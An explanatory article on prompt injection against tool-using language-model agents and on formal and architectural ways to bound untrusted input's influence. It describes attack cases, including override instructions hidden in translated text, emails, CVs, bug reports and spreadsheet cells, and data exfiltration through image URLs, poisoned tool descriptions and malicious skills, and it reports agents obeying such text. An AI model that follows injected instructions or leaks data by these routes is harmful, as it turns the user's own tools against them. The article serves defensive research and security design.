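# Bounding how much untrusted input can steer a model's outputs

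## How untrusted text comes to steer a model

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing each token from all the tokens before it. Developers now connect models to mailboxes, browsers, file stores and payment systems, so much of what a model reads comes from people its user has never met. Untrusted input is any content that an attacker could have written or altered, such as an email body, a web page, a tool's result or an image. Prompt injection is an attack in which untrusted input makes a model act against the intent of its user or its operator, the organisation that deploys it. Bounding that influence means stating a limit on how far untrusted input can change what the model says or does, then enforcing the limit or proving that it holds.

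Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, introduced the name "prompt injection" after seeing an example from Riley Goodside. Goodside had asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate some English text into French. The text was itself an instruction to ignore the request and output a mocking phrase, and GPT-3 followed it. This harmed nobody, but the same failure matters much more in a model that can send email.

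### One sequence of tokens

A chat application joins messages from different sources into a single string and feeds that string to the model, as Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. The system message contains the developer's standing instructions, user messages contain the user's requests, and assistant messages contain the model's replies. Tool messages contain the results of tools, which are external functions, such as a mailbox search, that the model can ask the application to run. Special marker tokens show where each message starts and which role it has. A description of OpenAI's harmony format, in a copy hosted by IBM, gives an example in which only markers separate a system message containing the current date from the developer message that follows, which orders the model to answer in riddles.

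OpenAI trains its models to rank system messages above developer messages, developer messages above user messages, and user messages above tool results. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that extra training on conflicts between these roles raised the score of a version of GPT-5 Mini from 0.84 to 0.95 on an internal test of conflicts between system and user messages. On conflicts between system and developer messages, its score stayed at 0.86. Such training makes a model more likely to follow this ranking, but no part of the software enforces the ranking when the model fails to follow it.

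SQL injection is a similar problem that programmers have largely solved. An attacker types a database command into a web form, and careless software runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the visitor's text to the database in a form that the engine never interprets as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent fix, because a model only predicts the next token and makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions. The article compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to plan for the risk that remains.

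How text sounds can outweigh its role marker inside a model. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers of five different roles and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activations, which role's markers surrounded a token. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only from the trace that the markers left. They then took 200 real conversations and put the users' text under the tool marker. The text still sounded like a user, and in all four models the classifier gave the user role a probability of 76 to 88% and the tool role never more than 20%.

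The same measurement predicted whether attacks would succeed. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to leak a file by planting a command in a web page. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the classifier rated the command least like user text, and 70% of the time when it rated the command most like user text. The models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for larger systems.

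An instruction's position also affects whether a model follows it, in ways that no designer intended. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) gave 14 open-weight models sets of instructions that no single reply could satisfy, and varied only how the instructions arrived. Among replies that followed either of two conflicting lines, 72 to 95% followed the first when both lines were in one message, but only 23 to 63% did when the lines were in separate messages. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model in every setting followed an operator's policy at the start of the conversation less often when it was in the real system message than when it was in an ordinary user message with a label on it. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, when they acted at all, still followed the operator's policy in most conflicts, while the Qwen models mostly followed a later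 instruction. The conflicts were over harmless matters such as the spelling of a field name, so the results show how models rank instructions but give little direct evidence of how well they resist an attacker.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that the fault lies in the architecture. A model converts each token into a vector, and a given token gets the same vector whether the operator or an attacker wrote it. Imagine an ideal observer who sees one internal representation and must guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, when both are equally likely. The observer's lowest possible error rate is

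½ × (1 − TV)

where TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of representations. It is 0 when trusted and untrusted text produce identical distributions and 1 when the distributions do not overlap at all, so any overlap guarantees some error. For the initial vectors the overlap is certain, because operators and attackers use the same words. For the deeper representations, which already reflect context, Pant and colleagues assume it. That is a lot to assume, since whether a model can learn to keep the two apart is much of what is in dispute, and the formula would allow training to make the error very small. The result also leaves out systems in which something outside the model decides whether a tool may run. Still, nobody has shown that a model separates the two perfectly from within, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026)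 gives the corresponding practical advice: delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful, but they do not create a hard security boundary.

### The agent loop

An agent is a system in which an application repeatedly runs a model, with tools, until a task is finished. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to summarise recent emails about a project's progress and send the summary to the user's manager. One email in the mailbox comes from an attacker.

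1. The application puts the user's request after the system message, adds a description of the available tools, and passes the whole string to the model.
2. The model outputs either an answer or a request for a tool call. Here it requests a search of the mailbox for emails about the project.
3. The application reads the name of the tool and its arguments out of the model's output and runs the search.
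4. The mailbox returns the matching emails, and the application appends them to the conversation as a tool result. The attacker's text is now in the same string as the user's request.
5. The application passes the longer string to the model, which drafts a summary and requests a call that would send it to the manager. The application runs that call, appends the result, and goes round again until the model outputs a final answer for the user.

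The model outputs text that names a tool, but only the application can run the tool. The application can always decline, so a defender can add a check there. However, nothing is removed from the conversation, so once the attacker's email enters at step 4, it remains part of the input for every later output, including outputs unrelated to reading mail. In this simple design, the model that reads the attacker's email is also the planner, the model that chooses which tools to call.

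Costa and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot change the user's request, system message or tool descriptions, but can tamper with data that tools fetch from untrusted sources and can observe the effects of some tool calls. Even a single email mixes trusted and untrusted data, and the model receives both as text. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, point out that the mail service generates the sender field and message identifier, while whoever wrote the email controls the subject and body.

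### What the attacker's email can change

The crudest outcome is an action the user never asked for. The attacker's email contains an instruction to forward the newest message in the mailbox to an outside address, the planner requests the tool call, and the application runs it. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes a documented case on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An attacker posted what looked like an ordinary bug report in a public project. When a user asked an agent to deal with the report, the agent fetched information from the user's private projects and published it in the public one.

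A subtler email changes a value in the assistant's plan without changing the steps. Suppose it gives a false new address for the manager. The assistant summarises the project as the user asked, but sends the summary to the attacker. This is called a data-flow attack, and checking the names and order of the tool calls would not reveal it, because the user expected every call. Such an attack may not need an instruction. Choi and colleagues wrote email bodies that imitated the layout of the mailbox's results, so that a model mistook part of one email for a separate message from a trusted sender. Against recent defences for agents, this disguised data succeeded up to 50% of the time, compared with at most 0.7% for ordinary injected instructions.

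In the last case, the assistant sends the right kind of message to the right person, but the message is false. The colleagues' emails report a delay, the attacker's email leads the model to leave it out, and the manager reads that all is well. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) foresaw this in *Not what you've signed up for* and warned that people may trust a wrong summary because of its confident tone. Chang and colleagues put the wrong recipient and the false summary in one category because both keep the sequence of actions and alter only the content, but the two pose quite different problems for a defender. Ordinary code can check a recipient against the manager's address in the company directory, but it has no comparable record for checking whether a summary is truthful.

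A model's text output can also leak data without a tool call. In another case that Chang and colleagues collect, an instruction in a spreadsheet cell led a command-line assistant to output a particular sequence of characters. The Terminal program on the user's Mac interpreted the sequence and sent a network request containing data from other rows of the spreadsheet.

A filter often cannot recognise an injected instruction by its wording because, as Chang and colleagues explain, whether the instruction is an injection depends on what the user asked for. Suppose a document contains a line asking the reader to send the completed report to an address given below. If the user wants a summary of the document, that line is material for the summary. If the user wants the agent to carry out the document's instructions, the same line is a legitimate command. A filter that is given only the document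 cannot distinguish these cases.

### Direct and indirect injection, words and pixels

The email attack is an indirect prompt injection. The attacker has no access to the assistant and plants text where one of its tools will fetch it. Greshake and colleagues, who introduced the concept, describe text placed on a web page for a search to retrieve, and text that the attacker sends, as in an email. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it for interview. In a direct injection, the attacker can reach the agent's own input. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes cases where the attacker appends instructions to an otherwise harmless request. Goodside's translation trick was also direct. The distinction affects whom a defence can trust. In the email example the user is the victim, so a defence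 can judge everything that follows against the user's request.

An attacker can also put words in an image, and a model that accepts images may read and follow them as it would any other text. Greshake and colleagues constructed an early example of a prompt hidden in an image. Another method is to make pixel changes that are too small for a person to notice but calculated to shift the model's output. A program that extracts text from images may catch the written words, but it will miss the altered pixels because they contain no words.

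### Measuring attacks and useful work

Researchers measure the outcome with two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes, measured without attacks unless stated otherwise. Neither means much alone, since an agent that refuses every request scores zero on both.

Many defences in this field report both numbers on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for testing agents that use tools on untrusted data. It simulates four settings: an office workspace with email, calendar and files; the messaging service Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. Each setting has user tasks, such as paying a bill, and attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every task with every goal in the same setting.

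| Setting | User tasks | Attacker goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The collection has since grown to over 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). The attacker's text is placed where a stranger's text would naturally appear, such as the body of an email. After each run, fixed code checks whether the money moved or the message went out in the simulated world. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using another language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

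AgentDojo also measures utility under attack, which counts the pairs in which the agent completes the user's task and the attack causes no side effect. A low attack success rate can be misleading. In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that this was because weak models often failed to carry out the attacker's task even after the injection had steered them towards it. A falsified summary counts as a successful attack only if the benchmark includes it as an attacker's goal. A defence can also score well against a fixed set of attacks simply because it blocks those particular ones. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore made AgentDojo extensible so that others could add adaptive attacks, which are designed or optimised against the particular defence under test.

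### Four families of defence

Isolation keeps untrusted input away from the planner and gives it to a quarantined model, which can read the emails but cannot call any tool. Information-flow control labels each piece of data with how far the system can trust it and who may read it. Ordinary code then checks those labels against a fixed policy before an action runs. A certificate is a proof that an output stays the same under every change within a stated attacker budget, such as one forged email among ten. An input gate blocks, alters or weakens untrusted input before or while the model reads it.

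## Writing down what is to be bounded

A claim that an assistant is safe from prompt injection could mean that no email can make it write to a stranger, or only that few emails in a particular test did. Readers can compare such claims once each includes three details: which output the defence protects, what changes the attacker can make to the untrusted input (the attacker's budget), and how strong the guarantee is.

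### The protected output and the attacker's budget

A defence may protect the agent's choice of tools, the arguments it passes to them, the data that leaves the system, or the text of an answer. Protecting one can leave the others open, so *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines separate properties. Instruction integrity requires every action to trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user. Data-flow integrity limits where a tool call may send a value based on the value's origin, so a password that the agent reads while debugging a program cannot end up in an outgoing email.

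Judgment integrity concerns the agent's conclusions. Suppose a scientific paper contains a sentence praising itself as the best work in its field, and an agent reviewing the paper gives it a higher score as a result. The agent has made no forbidden tool call, but the attacker has changed its verdict. Qu and colleagues write the requirement as

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

where q is the user's request, d is the untrusted data, J is the agent's decision, and δ is any added content that leaves the correct answer unchanged. Systems that only restrict tool calls do not enforce this property. It is also hard to test, because someone must first decide which additions leave the correct answer unchanged.

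Attackers' budgets range from very small to unlimited. An attacker might control one field of one email, k of the documents a search returns, or d tokens of text, or might change an image's pixels up to a fixed distance from the original. *APEX* (2026), which describes a defence that checks an agent's operations before they take effect, assumes that attackers can inject arbitrary content through any source the developers have registered.

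A statement that promises secrecy must also specify what the attacker can observe. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives an example in which a user approves the exact text of a reply, and the software permits one message with that text. An injected instruction makes the model try to send a private value first. The software normally blocks this, and the approved reply goes out at its planned step. But if the private value equals the approved reply, the injected call succeeds and the same message goes out one step early. An attacker who can time the messages learns whether the private value matches the reply, but one who sees only the messages learns nothing.

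### Noninterference

The strongest guarantee is noninterference, which means that changing the untrusted input changes nothing the defence protects. Goguen and Meseguer defined it for multi-user computer systems in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). One group of users does not interfere with another if deleting all the first group's commands from any command history leaves the second group's outputs the same. For instance, if a file did not exist at the start, and the commands that create or edit it do not interfere with a user, the system will always report to that user that the file does not exist.

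The same idea covers both secrets and attacks. To protect a secret, an engineer requires that changing it does not change what an outsider sees. To protect an agent, the engineer requires that changing the untrusted input does not change the protected output. Let A(t, u) be everything the agent does when it receives trusted input t and untrusted input u, and let P pick out the protected part. Noninterference then means that

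P(A(t, u)) = P(A(t, u′)) for every t, u and u′.

A language model may choose its tokens partly at random, so in practice the comparison is between probabilities. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) compares an attacker's content with harmless content that gives the agent the same permitted information, and requires that the probability of a forbidden output differ by at most a small tolerance, ε, between the two.

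In the email example, noninterference is a sensible goal for the choice of recipient alone, because the summary should go to the manager whatever the emails contain. But if P covers all of the assistant's behaviour, the manager must receive the same words whether the project is on time or a year late. A reply to an email also has to depend on that email. The same conflict arises with secrets. Dongol describes a calendar assistant that sends the user's availability to anyone who requests a meeting. The user wants this, even though the requester may be an attacker. Costa and colleagues conclude that full noninterference would effectively ban any tool with publicly visible effects once the agent has called a tool that may read secrets.

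Engineers can write exceptions to the rule. Declassification permits a stated release of secret data, and endorsement treats a piece of untrusted data as trusted from then on. But an agent makes a new plan for each task, so someone would have to write new exceptions each time.

### Comparison with an agent that ignores injections

*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) proposes avoiding task-by-task exceptions by comparing the real agent with an imaginary reference agent. The reference agent has the same plan and the same checks, but its model reads untrusted content and never obeys it. The paper requires that an attacker can make the real agent do only what an attacker could also make the reference agent do, given the same trusted inputs but possibly different untrusted content.

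Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. An injected line that makes the agent send a second payment to Mallory violates this requirement, because no invoice could make the reference agent pay twice. A line that makes the agent delete Bob's email also violates it. But a line that makes the agent change the payee to Mallory does not, because an invoice that named Mallory as payee would produce the same payment.

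That verdict will surprise a user whose money has gone to Mallory. Dongol argues that the flaw is in a plan that lets an invoice determine the payee, so the plan should be fixed. The version for secrets has a similar gap. If the task lets an outsider guess a secret and learn whether the guess was right, an injection that reveals the entire secret still passes, because for any two possible secrets, some guess could already have told them apart. The comparison therefore isolates only what an injection adds to a task, so someone still has to examine what the task itself allows.

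### Control-flow integrity

Control-flow integrity is a narrower guarantee that protects only the plan. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) define it as the guarantee that the planner alone determines which calls run, in what order and under what conditions. Untrusted input therefore cannot add actions to the plan or change its structure. In the email example, the plan is to search, summarise and send, and an email asking the assistant to forward other messages cannot add a fourth step.

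Data-flow attacks, such as a false summary or a wrong address for the manager, remain possible. If a plan contains branches, the attacker may also influence which branch runs. Foerster and colleagues count this as a data-flow attack too, because the planner wrote every branch in advance.

### Tasks that depend on the data

Control-flow integrity permits more useful work on some tasks than on others. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls, with the same final response, solves it whatever the data are. If S(d) is the set of action sequences that solve the task when the stored data are d, this means at least one sequence belongs to S(d) for all d. All other tasks are data-dependent.

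One of their data-independent examples is a request to read the top three emails and send them to a user on Slack. The planner can write both calls before it sees any email, because the second call can refer to the result of the first by name. Asking for a summary adds one step, in which a quarantined model reads the emails and writes the summary. The planner then passes the summary on without reading it. The summary for the manager is also data-independent, as long as the manager's address doesn't come from the emails.

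One example of a data-dependent task is checking the top three emails for a meeting request and creating a calendar event if there is one. The correct sequence of actions depends on whether there is a request. Costa and colleagues classify only 2 of the 40 workspace tasks in AgentDojo as data-dependent, but 7 of the 16 banking tasks and 9 of the 21 Slack tasks.

A planner can handle the meeting request by writing both branches in advance, but this doesn't work when a user asks the agent to complete whatever is due today in a to-do app, because the entries determine the steps. If a stranger can add entries, the user has given that stranger some legitimate control over the plan, and no defence can remove all of that control and still let the agent complete the task.

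### A limit in bits

For data-dependent tasks, a designer can limit how much information passes from the untrusted input to the planner. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) gives the capacity of a noiseless channel as the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outputs, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit.

In Costa and colleagues' solution to the meeting task, a quarantined model reads the emails and passes only a yes or no to the planner. An attacker can trigger an unwanted calendar event, but cannot use that answer to give the planner a command or an address. This limits how much information the attacker can send to the planner, but not how much harm a wrong answer can do. If the answer decides whether the agent pays an invoice, an attacker who controls that one bit can trigger the payment.

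### Explicit secrecy

In *Explicit Secrecy*, Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues distinguish two ways a program can leak a secret. In a direct flow, the program computes a public value from the secret, for example by adding one to it and storing the result where anyone can read it. In an implicit flow, the secret determines which instruction runs, as when a program outputs 1 if the secret is zero and 2 otherwise. This program never copies the secret, but anyone who knows how it works can tell from the output whether the secret is zero.

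Explicit secrecy blocks direct flows but permits inferences from the path a program takes. Schoepe and colleagues take the path that the program actually followed and treat all the changes it made to the stored data as one function, g. If two sets of stored data, d₁ and d₂, differ only in their secrets and so look the same to an outsider, then g(d₁) and g(d₂), together with any outputs along the way, must look the same too. The definition permits inferences from the path because it never compares one path with another.

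Suppose the user asks the assistant to read confidential project emails and, if they report a delay, to send a supplier the sentence "Please confirm your delivery date". The supplier receives no confidential text, so explicit secrecy holds. But a supplier who knows how the assistant works can infer the delay from receiving the message. FIDES, Costa and colleagues' labelling system, enforces explicit secrecy because a stricter rule that also prevented such inferences would block too many tasks.

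Explicit secrecy limits what an attack can leak, but does not prevent the attack. An injected instruction could still make the assistant send an unwanted message, as long as the recipient is allowed to read everything in it. Schoepe and colleagues point out that the definition can be reversed to protect trusted data. The reversed definition prevents untrusted text from flowing directly into a protected argument, but the text may still affect which of several trusted values the assistant uses.

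### Certificates and measured rates

None of these promises ensures that the summary is true. A certificate can guarantee part of an answer, provided the attacker changes no more than an assumed amount of the input. For a mailbox of ten emails, it might establish that the assistant would still report a delay if an attacker had rewritten any one of them. That certificate would not cover an attacker who rewrote two.

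The proof establishes the same equation as noninterference, except that u is now the mailbox the assistant actually received and u′ ranges only over mailboxes within the budget, so each mailbox needs its own certificate. Some methods establish a certificate only with high statistical confidence. One example is smoothing, which combines a model's answers to many randomly altered copies of the input. A certificate is valid even if the model's answer is wrong, because it shows only that no mailbox within the budget would change that answer.

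A measured attack success rate is the weakest guarantee, because an attacker can try something outside the test. Alpay and Alpay placed marked secrets and forbidden action names in untrusted text and checked whether the exact markers appeared in a model's output. A marker in the output proves a violation, but a missing marker is much weaker evidence that none occurred, since the model might have paraphrased the secret. They also subtracted the rate at which the markers appear without an attack, so that chance appearances do not count as successes.

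Alpay and Alpay distinguish defences that remove forbidden content from those that surround it with warnings. If a filter removes the only copy of a secret, the model can output that secret only by inventing it, and a designer can use that fact in a proof. A warning leaves the secret where the model can read it, so any assurance depends on how the model behaves.

A system can offer guarantees of different strengths for different outputs. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a system in which ordinary code chooses the operation and authorises outside actions using only trusted inputs, and proves that untrusted text cannot change either decision. The proof does not cover the answer's wording. On a held-out test with Gemma 4 26B, the share of attacks that the defence resisted rose from 27% to 94%, and it was 87% under adaptive attack. A summary that mentioned only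 the proof would mislead anyone who relies on the answer's wording.

### Assumptions under the proof

Every proof about an agent relies on assumptions about the software around the model, including that the labels are correct. Costa and colleagues infer who may read an email from its sender and recipients, which is too strict if somebody has shared it more widely. Labeling untrusted data as trusted can let an attacker in directly. Dongol warns that a calendar is not a trusted source if outsiders can add invitations to it.

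Proofs also commonly assume that tools do only what their descriptions state. Qu and colleagues argue that this assumption fails for agents that install add-ons called skills from strangers. In a campaign called ClawHavoc, attackers placed over 1,000 malicious skills on ClawHub, a public collection, to steal passwords and cryptocurrency. An audit of 42,447 skills found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them. If the email-sending tool copies every message to an attacker, checking its arguments does not prevent the leak.

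The enforcement code must also be correct, and the model must have no way around it. Dongol's proofs hold only if every tool call and every read of untrusted content passes through the checking code. They fail if the agent also has an unmonitored browser, or if it carries untrusted text into a session that is supposed to start fresh. Displaying an answer can also break the assumptions. In an attack called EchoLeak, an email contained instructions for Microsoft 365 Copilot to put the user's data into the web address of an image in its answer, and the user's software then sent the data out by fetching the image.

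Even when all these conditions hold, a proof is no substitute for measuring utility: software that denies every tool call satisfies Dongol's security definition.

### A bound for the email assistant

Suppose the assistant's plan is to search the mailbox for emails about the project, have a quarantined model summarise them, and send the summary to the manager's address in the company directory. The attacker knows this design and can send emails, but cannot alter the user's request, the directory, the tools, the labels or the enforcement code. The designer could then state the following target.

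| Protected output | Attacker's budget | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools run, and in what order | Any text in any number of emails | Control-flow integrity: the plan stays search, summarise, send |
| The recipient | Any text in any number of emails | Noninterference: the address always comes from the directory |
| Confidential text in the message | Any text in any number of emails | Explicit secrecy: text from an email reaches the manager only if the manager may read that email; a blocked message may still reveal that a restricted email exists |
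| Whether the summary reports a delay | One rewritten email among ten | A certificate that the report stays the same |
| The rest of the summary | A named set of adaptive attacks | A measured attack success rate, with no guarantee against other attacks |

Suppose the user also asks the assistant to book a meeting if the project is late. The task is now data-dependent, so the planner must write a branch for the booking, and the designer must add a row allowing the emails one bit of influence over whether that branch runs.

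## Keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans

The simplest way to stop emails from changing the assistant's plan is to use a planner that never reads them. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed building such an assistant from two models and ordinary software called the controller. The privileged model is the planner, which takes the user's request and chooses which tools to call. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and Willison tells designers to assume that an attacker could take it over at any moment. The controller handles the conversation with the user, runs both models and carries out the planner's tool calls.

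The controller never shows the planner an email, or anything the quarantined model has written about one. It stores each piece of text under a name, such as VAR1, and tells the planner only the name. The planner can use that name in a later tool call, and the controller replaces it with the stored text just before running the call. Willison allows an exception when the quarantined model only has to pick from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the output is exactly one of them and pass it to the planner.

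### The email example, message by message

Suppose the user again asks for a summary of a project's emails to be sent to the manager, but one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the newest message to an outside address.

| Step | What the planner sees | What the quarantined model sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The controller passes on the user's request | The request and the list of tools | Nothing |
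| 2. The planner requests a mailbox search; the controller runs it and stores the emails as VAR1 | The name VAR1 | Nothing |
| 3. The planner requests a summary of VAR1; the controller puts the emails into the quarantined model's prompt | Nothing new | The request for a summary and the full text of the emails, including the attacker's |
| 4. The quarantined model writes a summary; the controller stores it as VAR2 | The name VAR2 | Its own summary |
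| 5. The planner requests an email to the manager with VAR2 as the body; the controller fills in the text and sends it | Confirmation that the email went out | Nothing |

The attacker's instruction reaches only the quarantined model, at step 3. That model may follow it by writing a request to forward a message, but the controller does not run tool calls from its output. The request becomes part of VAR2, and the manager receives a strange summary. In the basic agent loop, the same instruction would have stayed in the planner's input for the rest of the task.

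### A whole plan or one action at a time

In Willison's example, the planner requests one action at a time. CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, has the planner write the whole plan as a program before the agent reads anything untrusted. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) describes a Python-like program that an interpreter runs step by step, calling a quarantined model whenever a step needs untrusted text. CaMeL's programs for AgentDojo tasks averaged about 52 lines, with 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches.

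FIDES, the labelling system from Costa and colleagues, calls the planner again after every action. The planner reads the history so far, with variable names in place of untrusted results. FIDES hides only what an attacker could have written, so a planner looking at bank transactions may see the amounts and dates but not the subject lines. The planner can therefore use trusted results to choose its next step, whereas a CaMeL planner has to anticipate them. In the meeting task, a FIDES planner decides after the quarantined model returns yes or no, while a CaMeL planner writes both branches in advance.

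By Costa and colleagues' count, a planner can complete 38 of AgentDojo's 40 workspace tasks with tool results hidden from it. It can complete 19 of these by passing results from one tool to another unread, and the other 19 if a quarantined model reads or summarises text for it. These figures assume that the planner makes no mistakes with the variables. GPT-4o sometimes confused their names, and replacing it with OpenAI's o1 reasoning model raised the share of travel tasks that FIDES completed from 41% to 68%.

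Neither design can safely carry out steps that a stranger wrote, as in the to-do app example. A FIDES planner can open the hidden variable and read the steps, but the policy checks then block consequential actions because the planner has read untrusted text. This happened in many AgentDojo banking tasks, where the user asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Costa and colleagues consider these failures intended behavior.

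A planner that sees only part of the data can also make bad decisions when there is no attack. One banking task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The FIDES planner saw a large amount, classified it as suspicious and changed the password without reading the transaction's subject line. AgentDojo scored this as a success, but a careful person would have read it first.

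Calling the planner again after every step greatly increases token use. Foerster and colleagues rebuilt CaMeL and FIDES for agents that operate a computer through its screen. On the same 60 tasks, with five attempts at each, CaMeL completed 65.0% and FIDES completed 66.7%. CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, while FIDES used 29.6 times as many because its planner received the full history again at every step.

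*Twin Agent* (2026) is one of two less rigid proposals from that year. One agent explores the untrusted material and sends compact hints to a second agent, which takes the actions. The designer can trade safety against usefulness by changing the size of the hints. The design suits tasks that can't be planned in advance, but the hints may carry an attacker's influence, and the paper provides test results rather than a formal guarantee.

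In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) object to building the split between two models into every agent. In their programming language, a program can copy the current conversation, let the copy read an untrusted document, then discard the copy and continue from the original. The value the copy returns still carries a label recording where it came from. The programmer, or a model that writes the program, can isolate as much or as little as the task needs.

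### Fixed menus and separate workers

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) collects six ways of building agents on the principle that untrusted input must not be able to trigger any consequential action once a model has read it. Three of the patterns are a plan fixed in advance, Willison's two models, and a program in the style of CaMeL. A fourth deals with direct injection by deleting the user's message once it is no longer needed. For example, if a customer tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a huge discount, the system turns the message into a database query for the current offers, and the model that writes the reply never sees the original message.

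The strictest pattern is the action selector, which lets the model choose only from a fixed list of actions. For example, a customer service chatbot might only be able to send a link to the customer's last order or open the page for changing a password. The results of these actions never return to the model, so text planted in them cannot affect what it does next. This also means that the chatbot cannot read or summarise an email.

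Another pattern uses a separate model instance to read each document. Suppose a user asks an agent to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounting department. Each instance reads one file and returns only whether it is an invoice, and a final step sends the matching files. An attacker can get a malicious file sent to the accountants, but could have done that by writing a real invoice. The malicious file cannot affect how the agent judges any other file. If one quarantined model read all the files together, that file could mislead it about every one of them.

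Beurer-Kellner and colleagues let the final step be either ordinary code that tolerates a few corrupted answers or, if the workers' answers are too restricted to contain an instruction, a model with tools. That protection is lost if the model also opens the files to write a covering note. Even the filenames are a risk, since an attacker may have chosen them.

| Design | What reaches the planner | A task it can do | A task it cannot do |
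|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed menu | The user's request only | Send a customer the link to an order | Summarise an email |
| Whole plan in advance (CaMeL) | The request and the tool descriptions | Summarise emails and send the result; follow branches it foresaw | Carry out steps listed in an untrusted document |
| One action at a time (FIDES) | Variable names, trusted results and short checked answers | The same, and choose a step after seeing a trusted result | Carry out untrusted steps without exposing the planner |
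| One worker per document | A restricted answer about each document | Pick the invoices out of a folder | Compare the wording of two contracts |

### What the guarantee leaves open

Isolating the planner gives the system control-flow integrity, so untrusted text cannot add an action to the plan. Dongol compares such a system with its reference agent, which gets honest answers from the quarantined model. The real agent differs only in that the attacker chooses those answers.

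A wrong answer from the quarantined model can leak a secret even when the plan runs exactly as written. In Dongol's example, the plan reads the user's private notes and an attacker's email, asks the quarantined model for a reply based on both, and sends the reply to the attacker. A correct reply would depend only on the email, but an injected instruction makes the model quote the notes, and the planner's own call sends them out. A check on where the text came from would stop this leak, but it would also stop the correct reply, because both come from a model that has read the notes.

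Costa and colleagues point out that one email could make the quarantined model return an empty project summary. The planner cannot detect this because it receives only the variable name VAR2, not the summary's text. False summaries and wrong addresses remain possible for the same reason.

An injection can also target the person who reads the output. Willison describes one that makes the quarantined model encode private data as gibberish and invite the user to paste it into an attacker's website in return for a funny picture. Separating the models doesn't prevent this attack because it involves no tool call. To prevent leaks like EchoLeak, Willison would allow links and images in a displayed summary only if their addresses are approved.

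### How untrusted text gets back to the planner

Any text the quarantined model writes may contain a copy of the attacker's instruction. Developers often feed one model's output into another's prompt, but feeding the quarantined model's output to the planning model undoes their separation. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a commentary on the paper of the same name, recommends assuming that an attacker who gets any text into a prompt controls everything the model outputs afterward, including its tool calls.

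Costa and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo show that letting a planner open hidden variables keeps most of the protection against attacks but loses the guarantee. No attacks succeeded against a planner that could never open a hidden variable. FIDES lets its planner open them, and 21 attacks succeeded against it with the policy checks switched off. Against the basic agent, which hides nothing, 152 succeeded.

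Users can also expose the planner to untrusted text by pasting part of a web page into a request. Willison's design doesn't prevent this because it treats whatever the user types as trusted. Willison called the proposal "pretty bad", mainly because programmers could mistakenly let untrusted text through each time they add a feature.

Code outside the protected part of a system can also leak secrets. CaMeL runs its programs in an interpreter that tracks secret data, but Garby and colleagues found that runs are restarted after a failure by an ordinary Python loop without this tracking. Whether the policy blocks a run can depend on a secret, so each run can reveal one bit. Because the loop allows repeated attempts, the entire secret can leak one bit at a time.

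### Tool descriptions

If an outside developer wrote the tool descriptions in the planner's prompt, the planner reads untrusted text before it plans, so writing the plan early does not prevent that text from influencing the plan.

Dongol analyses two reported attacks that break Costa and colleagues' assumption that an attacker cannot change tool descriptions. In tool poisoning, a malicious tool's description tells the agent to pass the user's secret login key to that tool in a hidden argument. In shadowing, the description tells the agent to send the user's email to the attacker through a different, trustworthy tool, so blocking only the malicious tool does not stop the attack. Dongol proves that, in a formal model, blocking every tool except the user's intended email command stops both attacks from leaking data, but the proof assumes that the descriptions cannot alter the plan. In the reported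 shadowing attack, the language model planned the email itself after reading the descriptions.

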